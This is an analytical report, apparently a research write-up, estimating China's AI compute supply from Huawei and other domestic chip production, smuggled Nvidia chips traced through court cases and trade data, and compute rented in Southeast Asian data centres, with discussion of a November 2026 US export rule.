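The published estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000, and those for 2026 from 250,000 to 2 million. The table converts the main ones at Epoch's ratings for the 910C and 950, with a 910B at about a third of an H100. For 2025 it gives Epoch's total the same mix of chips as SemiAnalysis's:

| Estimate | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 | Chips, 2026 | H100e, 2026 |
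|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 570,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| McGuire, median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 320,000 | 1,000,000 | 650,000 |
| McGuire, high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 630,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 560,000 | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

McGuire called 800,000 chips in 2025 double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months before. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which looks very much like the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, moved back a year by mistake. If so, McGuire's "high" case for 2025 is the central estimate of the two groups that counted memory stacks.

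Those two groups aren't independent, however. Epoch's stockpile figure matches SemiAnalysis's, and Epoch's sales dataset takes its Huawei volumes directly from outside analysts. Bloomberg's sources described a smaller operation. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, they said Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. They also said the whole Ascend line would reach up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, or about 800,000 chips at two dies per chip.

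The 2026 estimates differ mainly over memory. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch instead finds enough old and smuggled memory for 430,000 910Cs and also counts 750,000 chips that need no HBM. From Chinese HBM alone, Epoch estimates 120,000 H100e, while SemiAnalysis estimates 200,000 or more.

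Even by SemiAnalysis's own counts, Huawei's memory stockpile could have lasted into 2026. Under Epoch's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging losses, the 805,000 chips made in 2025 would have used 7.3 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks. The rest would have been used up only if most of the chips made in 2024 also drew on the stockpile, and some of those probably used memory that Huawei had bought earlier. Epoch's estimate that some stacks were left over therefore seems plausible, but the amount is uncertain by enough memory for a few hundred thousand chips.

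The Institute for Progress's forecast that Chinese output in 2026 would be 1–2% of US production was also too low. It estimated that a million H200s would be four times what China could make that year, which implies about 250,000 H100e. That is close to what SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory alone would support. IDC's count for Huawei in just the first half of 2026 has since exceeded both forecasts.

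### What "made in China" means

A 910C that was taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. Huawei designed the chip, but the parts that limit its production came from Taiwan and South Korea.

Huawei has been barred from using TSMC for its advanced chips, so it ordered through a front company, the chip designer Sophgo. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes* dates these orders to 2023 and 2024 and puts them at millions of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which US officials put the number at more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues say 2.9 million.

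SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 finished Huawei Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs with two, for a total of about 2 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough for all of them even if a fifth had been lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC also made many dies, and expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the dies in finished 910-series chips. The number of finished chips is consistent with either view, because dies without memory stay in storage instead of being made into chips.

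The share of Huawei's 2026 output that counts as domestic depends on the test. These figures apply four tests to Epoch's breakdown, on the assumption that TSMC made all the 910C dies and SMIC all the 950 dies:

| What has to be Chinese | Chips, 2026 | H100e, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |
| The processor factory | 1,070,000 | 540,000 |
| The processor factory and the memory maker | 990,000 | 500,000 |
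| The same, counting only chips with HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |

Under the strictest test, which excludes chips with foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output is about a seventh of the usual figure. Its 2025 output would be close to zero, since Epoch's model assumes that all of that year's chips used foreign memory. The Commerce Department's June 2025 claim that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year is hard to reconcile with IDC's survey, which put Huawei's shipments alone at more than 300,000 in six months. A narrower definition of "make" might explain the difference, but McGuire's account of the claim doesn't define the word.

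When counting the compute available to Chinese companies, it makes sense to classify chips by the designer's nationality, because a 910C with Korean memory runs the same models as one without it. The origin of the parts matters for predicting how many more chips Huawei can build.

### After the stockpile

Epoch AI expects the stockpiled foreign memory to run out during 2026. After that, Huawei's HBM will come from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker called XMC, and smuggling. Epoch, using SemiAnalysis's projections, estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, then 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

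Little of that growth adds to chip output in the same year, because the projections are for the rate at the end of each year and Epoch allows five months between starting a memory wafer and completing a chip. Accounting for both cuts its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Huawei must also share the memory with other Chinese designers, and Epoch puts its share of CXMT's HBM at 75% in 2026 and 65% in 2028. Even so, Chinese HBM alone would support about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, more than Huawei's 2026 output from all sources. That would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output.

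The 950PR, which needs no HBM, adds to that. Huawei could keep making chips like it, though its published designs through 2029 all have faster memory. Smuggled HBM could add more. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100e, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Judging by prices, the shortage was still acute in 2026. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and that of a 910C board from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. It also cites a report that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced type of memory, and plans a large expansion in 2027.

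### T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon

Other Chinese designers ship many chips but much less compute. ChinaTalk added up all the domestic chips sold to date in April 2026, taking its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI and relying largely on company reports for the rest:

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 0.56 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
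| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 | 0.37 |

The 90% interval for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Huawei accounts for about half of the chips and more than three quarters of the compute. T-Head is clearly second by number of chips, and its average chip is rated about the same as an Nvidia H20.

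The evidence is better for some of these companies than for Huawei. Cambricon is publicly listed, and its 2025 annual report gives the number of units it produced and sold, so Epoch AI can check its revenue-based model against that count. The counts for the smaller makers are older, and several stop around the middle of 2025. ChinaTalk also left out at least two companies that have shipped 10,000 chips or more, because their chips' specifications are unavailable. The missing sales are unlikely to change the total as much as the uncertainty over Huawei does.

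ChinaTalk's tally is also nearly a year out of date for Huawei, because the 1.25 million Huawei chips it counts are roughly those made in 2024 and 2025. If Epoch's forecast for 2026 is right, that year's production will more than double Huawei's cumulative compute, from about 700,000 H100e to about 1.6 million.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign foundries

Chinese designers other than Huawei could still use foreign foundries for some advanced chips until late 2026. BIS presumes that certain logic chips made on advanced processes are controlled data-centre chips, but a foundry or approved packaging company could overcome this presumption by attesting to the finished chip's characteristics, and then ship it without a licence. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, mainly to restrict rented computing, closed this route for designers that are in China or have a Chinese ultimate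 parent, including subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. These designers must now generally have BIS's approval or authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips of this kind made for unapproved designers, whatever their destination. The House Select Committee had complained that TSMC might still be able to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without checking them. The change also affects packaging companies, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises them and foundries to review their customer checks promptly.

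The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that TSMC responded within days, telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers will generally be able to order only 28- and 40-nanometre chips, without HBM or advanced packaging. BIS's list of approved designers includes no company from mainland China. One of the newspaper's sources said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November.

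It is less clear which AI chips this will stop. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, wrote that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, based on the same Financial Times report, named ByteDance and Baidu's Kunlun unit as Samsung customers but did not establish that Samsung had suspended their shipments. Nobody has published an estimate of how much compute is affected, and ChinaTalk left this part of the rule out of its model because the effect is hard to measure.

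ChinaTalk's April tally gives a rough ceiling for past supply, since all the designers other than Huawei together account for about 204,000 H100e, or 23% of the domestic total, and an unknown part of that came from Chinese factories. Future supply is harder to bound because these companies were growing and some had new designs on the way. They could move orders to SMIC, which SemiAnalysis had expected to have spare capacity, but by November Asianet Newsable reported capacity constraints there. Any that want HBM would also have to compete with Huawei for CXMT's output, which TrendForce reports Cambricon and T-Head are already testing.

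## Smuggled chips: estimates from court cases, the grey market and trade data

Smuggled chips do not appear as sales to China in anyone's accounts, so researchers rely on prosecutions and on reporters who talk to sellers, and have to guess how much of the smuggling these sources reveal. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's tally of legal imports is 463,000 H100e.

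The estimate combines two models. The diversion model counts chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the resale model counts chips on sale inside China. A smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the models should give about the same total.

### From known cases to a total

The diversion model starts from twelve alleged schemes involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Servers made by the Californian company Supermicro account for 141,000 H100e, and chips that reportedly went missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, account for 111,000. The other ten cases total about 30,000.

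Epoch AI's model leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed, which can make a large difference. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the defendant and his company, Hao Global, admitted the charges. The prosecutor said investigators had kept about $100 million of chips from going overseas. The model counts only the 1,776 H100s that reached China according to the plea deal, which would be worth roughly $50 million.

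The model then divides the cases by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI puts this detection rate at 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (one of its notes gives the upper end as 60%). The 25% draws on research into other offences, which suggests that the authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of illicit trade, since catching a repeat offender once also exposes the earlier shipments. But nobody has measured the rate for chips, and the total depends on it more than on anything else:

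| Share of smuggling detected | All alleged cases (282,000 H100e) ÷ share | Discounted cases (153,000 H100e) ÷ share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |

Dividing the total from the cases by a 25% detection rate gives 1.13 million H100e, about twice the model's median of 530,000. The model's estimate is lower because it first discounts the cases. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, then subtracts about 20% from the remainder for inaccurate reports. At the midpoint of each range, Supermicro falls to 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to 55,000. Adding the 30,000 from the smaller cases gives 191,000, and the 20% cut reduces that to the 153,000 in the table.

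The discounted column nearly reproduces the model's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of that interval's width comes from not knowing the detection rate. But the column's middle value is somewhat above 530,000, probably because midpoints only roughly represent the range that Epoch AI gave each case.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100 equivalents into China. The diversion model alone doesn't support that much confidence, because the discounted cases imply a total below 300,000 if more than about half of all smuggling has already surfaced.

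### What is proved about Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, the sales manager has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the $2.5 billion figure remains an allegation.

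The prosecutors expressly place only $510 million worth of the servers in China, all from April and May 2025. At the scheme's average price, that would buy about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the case list's figure for Supermicro. But the prosecutors also allege that most of the intermediary's orders went to China, so Epoch AI starts its range at half of the $2.5 billion.

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 50,000 missing chips were B200s, which gives the 111,000 H100e. But some of those chips could have been in warehouses or waiting for a data centre to open.

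Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer and says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it and found no violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* reports that Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion. Inspections aren't conclusive, though. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that Sun helped stage dummy servers for a US inspector after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

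On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which in practice cuts them off from American technology. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Later that year, Reuters examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* reports that the documents neither identify the final users nor show that any hardware reached China.

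The $13.3 billion should not replace the import figure in the calculation, because some of the contracts may never have led to deliveries and the same servers may appear in more than one. Trade records show purchases of at least $4.8 billion by Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

Epoch AI's index page still listed the April estimate in November 2026, with no sign of a revision. If investigators traced all 50,000 Megaspeed chips to China, the discounted case total would rise by about 29%, and if they found all of them elsewhere, it would fall by the same amount. The blended estimate would move less, because the resale model would not change.

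Prosecutors charged a California man in the autumn with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reports. At Supermicro's average price, that would be about 17,000 H100e. New cases like this should not simply be multiplied by four, because any servers sent in 2024 or 2025 would raise both the case total and the share of smuggling detected, so the estimate might hardly change.

### Counting the sellers

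The resale model multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by their average sales. "Grey" is the right word because Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips. Epoch AI largely takes both inputs from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It then allows for companies that arrange their own imports and never use a seller:

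*chips smuggled = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers*

Wall Street Journal reporters found about 70 sellers in July 2024, and Grunewald and Fist allowed for roughly half to double that number, or 38 to 150. They assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 75 sellers and about 1,565 chips per seller a year, which gives 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which raises the 2024 figure to 144,000. The simulation should give somewhat more, because a few very large sellers raise the total more than small ones lower it.

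The weak input is the number of chips per seller. Grunewald and Fist's average from press reports was about 200 a year, the bottom of the range they adopted. At that rate, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips a year. They allowed for higher volumes because reporters had also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest operations are most likely to avoid reporters. That is reasonable, but most of the estimate therefore depends on a handful of orders.

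Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per card listing. If the other listings had similar stock, sellers would have been offering about 100,000 processors in December 2024. That is consistent with their estimate for the year, but they call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and some listings were likely fake.

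For 2025, Epoch AI widens its range to between 20 and 200 sellers because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for much larger sellers in the months after the US government stopped H20 sales. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would bring in 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the newspaper missed the rest.

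Over both years the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Blending the two models

Epoch AI repeatedly draws a total from each model and takes a weighted average of each pair, giving the diversion model more weight because indictments state specific quantities. The blended median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because both distributions have a long upper tail and an occasional draw in the millions raises an average by more than a low draw can reduce it.

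Averaging the two models also narrows the interval, raising its lower end to 290,000, above that of either model, because two unusually low draws rarely coincide. The narrower interval is justified only if the models' errors are independent. Both models use some of the same press investigations, and the Supermicro servers may be among those the Financial Times saw on sale, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval, especially at the low end.

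### Three estimates, and what they share

Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI sets both beside its own, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | Grunewald and Fist (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
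| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The 2024 and 2025 medians from the two earlier estimates add up to 415,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is higher because it counts CNAS's rounded figure of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. The lower 2024 figure assumes that about a third of those chips were older A100s.

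In each year, Epoch AI's chip count is 24% to 30% higher than the other estimate, but its H100e figure is 54% higher, so much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the chips were Hoppers, compared with 67% for CNAS. For 2025, it assumes that about half were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The newer evidence supports the larger Blackwell share, because the Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most widely available model, and the Supermicro indictment covers B200s shipped from April 2025.

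The broad agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Only the diversion model adds much independent evidence, and nearly 90% of its case total comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed.

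These estimates depend strongly on press reporting. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. After a year of investigative reports, they raised their median estimate to 140,000.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on reporters finding sellers. In September 2026 Isabel Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch AI's April estimate, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the two countries' server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap, $3.2 billion, would arise if exporters hid the destination or contents of shipments from Malaysian officials while buyers declared the servers normally in China.

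At the average price of the Supermicro servers, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. At $30,000 per H100 it would buy 107,000, and fewer if the Chinese records reflect grey-market prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. So the gap is consistent with roughly 100,000 to 180,000 H100e arriving through Malaysia, a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Adding this to the median would probably count some servers twice, because they are already in the case list.

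The gap can also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them. If an ordinary server is built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China could therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have held no AI chips, or H20s that were legal at the time.

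However, some shipments are declared falsely. *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (The Next Web, 2026) describes 72 AI servers, declared as computer parts, that customs officers found in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. Under that label, the shipment would not have appeared in Malaysia's figures for server exports.

Searches of individual shipping records find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 450 chips, or a thousandth of Epoch AI's count. C4ADS says this total almost certainly understates the traffic, because it could count only chips named in the documents.

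### Who has them

Court cases identify the people who move the chips much more often than the companies that use them. Buying a restricted chip inside China breaks no Chinese law, so Chinese courts have no record of the buyers, and American prosecutors mostly pursue the sellers and intermediaries they can reach. Most of the identified buyers are small. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and the customer for one order of 2,400 H100s was an electrical appliance company.

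Alibaba is the one large AI company linked to both of the biggest cases. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that investigators traced the Supermicro servers to Alibaba through a company in Thailand. Alibaba denies receiving them. BIS listed Megaspeed along with companies including Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and that Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba's share of the Supermicro servers could be anywhere from nothing to 141,000 H100e, depending on whose account is correct.

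Dividing the 660,000 H100e among companies in proportion to their legal purchases would be a guess. Large companies have more money to spend on smuggled chips, but they also have more to lose if BIS blacklists them. Some of the chips may belong to small cloud providers that rent them to several AI developers, and a list of buyers would not show who uses those chips.

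## Compute rented outside China

In the fourth route, the chips stay outside China. Jacobs explains in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that a non-Chinese company keeps legal control of the hardware. The Chinese customer usually signs a long lease. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports contracts of five to seven years for capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

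Renting gives Chinese companies chips that they cannot buy. King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that neither the ban on Blackwell sales nor a reported cap of 75,000 H200s per customer applied to rentals. Alibaba and ByteDance began moving the training of their newest models to Singapore and Malaysia after the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Jacobs reports that DeepSeek is an exception because it had already bought enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that four Chinese labs trained six leading models on Blackwells, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

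Until November 2026 these rentals were generally legal, even when the data centre was in the United States. An October 2023 BIS rule banned the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule left unclear whether renting out a chip counted. BIS had also advised companies that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The Biden administration took a first step towards restricting rentals in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration shelved that May.

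Ownership data count a Blackwell that the American cloud company Oracle rents to ByteDance as American, so estimates of rented compute need other evidence.

### Bounds from what the clouds own

King sets an upper limit by starting from all the AI compute sold worldwide and removing what Chinese companies could not be renting:

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| All sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
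| Minus sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Minus what the leading US labs use | 11 million |
| Minus part of "Other", Epoch AI's category for unidentified buyers | 9 million |

The 9 million figure is correct only if Chinese companies rent every cloud chip that the leading American labs don't, leaving none for other customers. It is more than three times ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the compute available to China. King doesn't believe it either, and calls it outsized compared with what journalists have reported.

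The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from those press reports, and King thinks the true figure was probably close to it in May 2026 if the reports are accurate. The reported total could be too low, because reporters tend to hear about large contracts with well-known tenants and miss small ones, or too high, because some of the capacity they describe may not have been running yet.

The higher limit is thirteen times the lower one. King's main conclusion is that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the number, and King is not aware of the companies sharing with the US government any count they may keep.

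### The sites in Johor and Batam

Another approach is to look at individual data centres. Most of the large ones with Chinese tenants are in Johor, next to Singapore, and another is on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Using Epoch AI's site data, ChinaTalk found that the Johor and Batam sites with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026.

That is slightly more than King's lower limit for all rentals worldwide. It is also close to the 730,000 or so H100e that Huawei would have made in the same ten months if it produced at an even rate and met Epoch AI's forecast for the year.

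Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to the operator DayOne. The third, MY06, belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital backs. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam.

The 94% probably overstates how concentrated the rentals are, because small leases inside ordinary clouds are much harder to find than new campuses. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the ChinaTalk podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already a top customer of both Google and Oracle. Chips that ByteDance rents in a Google data centre shared with many other customers would not appear in a count of Chinese-linked sites.

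Site data can also be misleading when one company runs the building, another owns the chips and a third rents them. Oracle supplies ByteDance from several data centres in Malaysia, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), but ChinaTalk names Oracle only at Batam. Oracle may have put its chips in buildings run by DayOne or Bridge. If so, adding Oracle's Malaysian compute to DayOne's would count the same chips twice. Alternatively, Epoch AI may not track those sites.

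### From a third to a fifth

ChinaTalk has also modelled the total. In April 2026 it put rented compute at about 1 million H100e, more than a third of its 2.8 million total for China. In November it used a new model and put the share at about a fifth. The November figures below the first two rows are implied by ChinaTalk's numbers:

| | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | about 1.0 million H100e | about 1.2 million H100e |
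| Share of all Chinese compute | more than a third | about a fifth |
| All Chinese compute | 2.8 million H100e | 5.5 to 6 million H100e |
| Everything except rentals | 1.8 million H100e | 4.4 to 4.8 million H100e |

So the share fell because ChinaTalk's estimate of everything else more than doubled, while its estimate of rentals rose slightly.

Seven months of new chips can't explain most of that doubling. April's 1.8 million H100e would rise to only about 3.1 million even after adding Huawei's entire forecast output for 2026 (880,000), the most that H200 sales could have contributed (110,000) and a year of smuggling at ChinaTalk's 2025 rate (312,000). The remaining 1.3 million or more must come from much heavier smuggling in 2026, larger output from other Chinese designers or changes in the model. The drop from a third to a fifth is therefore not evidence that Chinese companies were relying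 less on rentals.

The April estimate of rentals may also have been too high. If the pool was 1.2 million H100e in November and the tracked sites had added 700,000 since January, it held about 500,000 at the start of the year. If it grew steadily, it would have reached roughly 700,000 by April, closer to King's 670,000 than to ChinaTalk's 1 million. This is a rough check, since the tracked sites and ChinaTalk's model don't cover exactly the same chips.

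In April, ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China's AI developers need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.8 million that Chinese companies had from other sources again leaves about 1 million for rentals. But an error in either total would change the rental figure by the same amount, and ChinaTalk's author says the demand estimate involved a good deal of guesswork.

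More recent estimates are close to the lower share. Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that rentals provide a fifth of the AI compute Chinese technology companies use and might have reached a third in 2027. The Institute for Progress put the share at 24% in October, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

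### A third of what?

ChinaTalk also says that rented clusters provide roughly 1.2 million H100e, a third of China's "frontier-usable" compute, which would put the total at about 3.6 million H100e. The wording could also mean that 1.2 million is the total, but ChinaTalk describes 1.12 million H200s as roughly equal to China's entire rented pool, so the 1.2 million must be the rented part.

"Frontier-usable" means suitable for training the most advanced models, which takes thousands of chips working closely together. When ChinaTalk models the effect of the new rule, it counts only installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000. This excludes a lot of domestic compute and very little rented compute, because Chinese-made chips tend to be in much smaller clusters than rented ones. The same 1.2 million is therefore a fifth of the larger total and a third of the smaller one.

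A cutoff of 2,000 chips is somewhat arbitrary because it ignores how fast each chip is. 2,000 Huawei 910Cs provide about 1,600 H100e, while 2,000 B200s provide about 5,000. ChinaTalk calls its results illustrative and compares the 1.2 million with the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Electricity use gives another rough check on the figure of 1.2 million H100e. Before the new rule, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese hyperscalers' overseas leases to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies they started at a little under 2. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100e. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, and a Blackwell needs considerably less per H100e. The figures are compatible if some of the leased capacity holds older chips or ordinary servers, or was still empty. If Blackwells filled most of it, 1.2 million would be too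 low.

### Who rents

ByteDance is probably the largest tenant. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. It is hard to think of another company that fits. ByteDance's share of the compute may differ from its share of revenue, because it may also pay DayOne to house the ordinary servers that store and stream video. The tenants of Bridge's MY06 are less clear. ChinaTalk thinks they are probably Chinese, and the only prospective Bridge tenant it names is Megaspeed, which once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia.

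ByteDance also rents from Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026. That would be around 140,000 H100e at the average price of the servers in the Supermicro case. It is unclear how much of this ByteDance was using. Mint describes ByteDance as an existing major customer, while CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times report, says Aolani planned to supply ByteDance.

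Less is known about Alibaba's rentals. Its subsidiary Apex prepaid billions of dollars for capacity in Southeast Asia. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the Dubai-based operator Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. Infobae reported in early November that both Alibaba and ByteDance still had large contracts with American providers.

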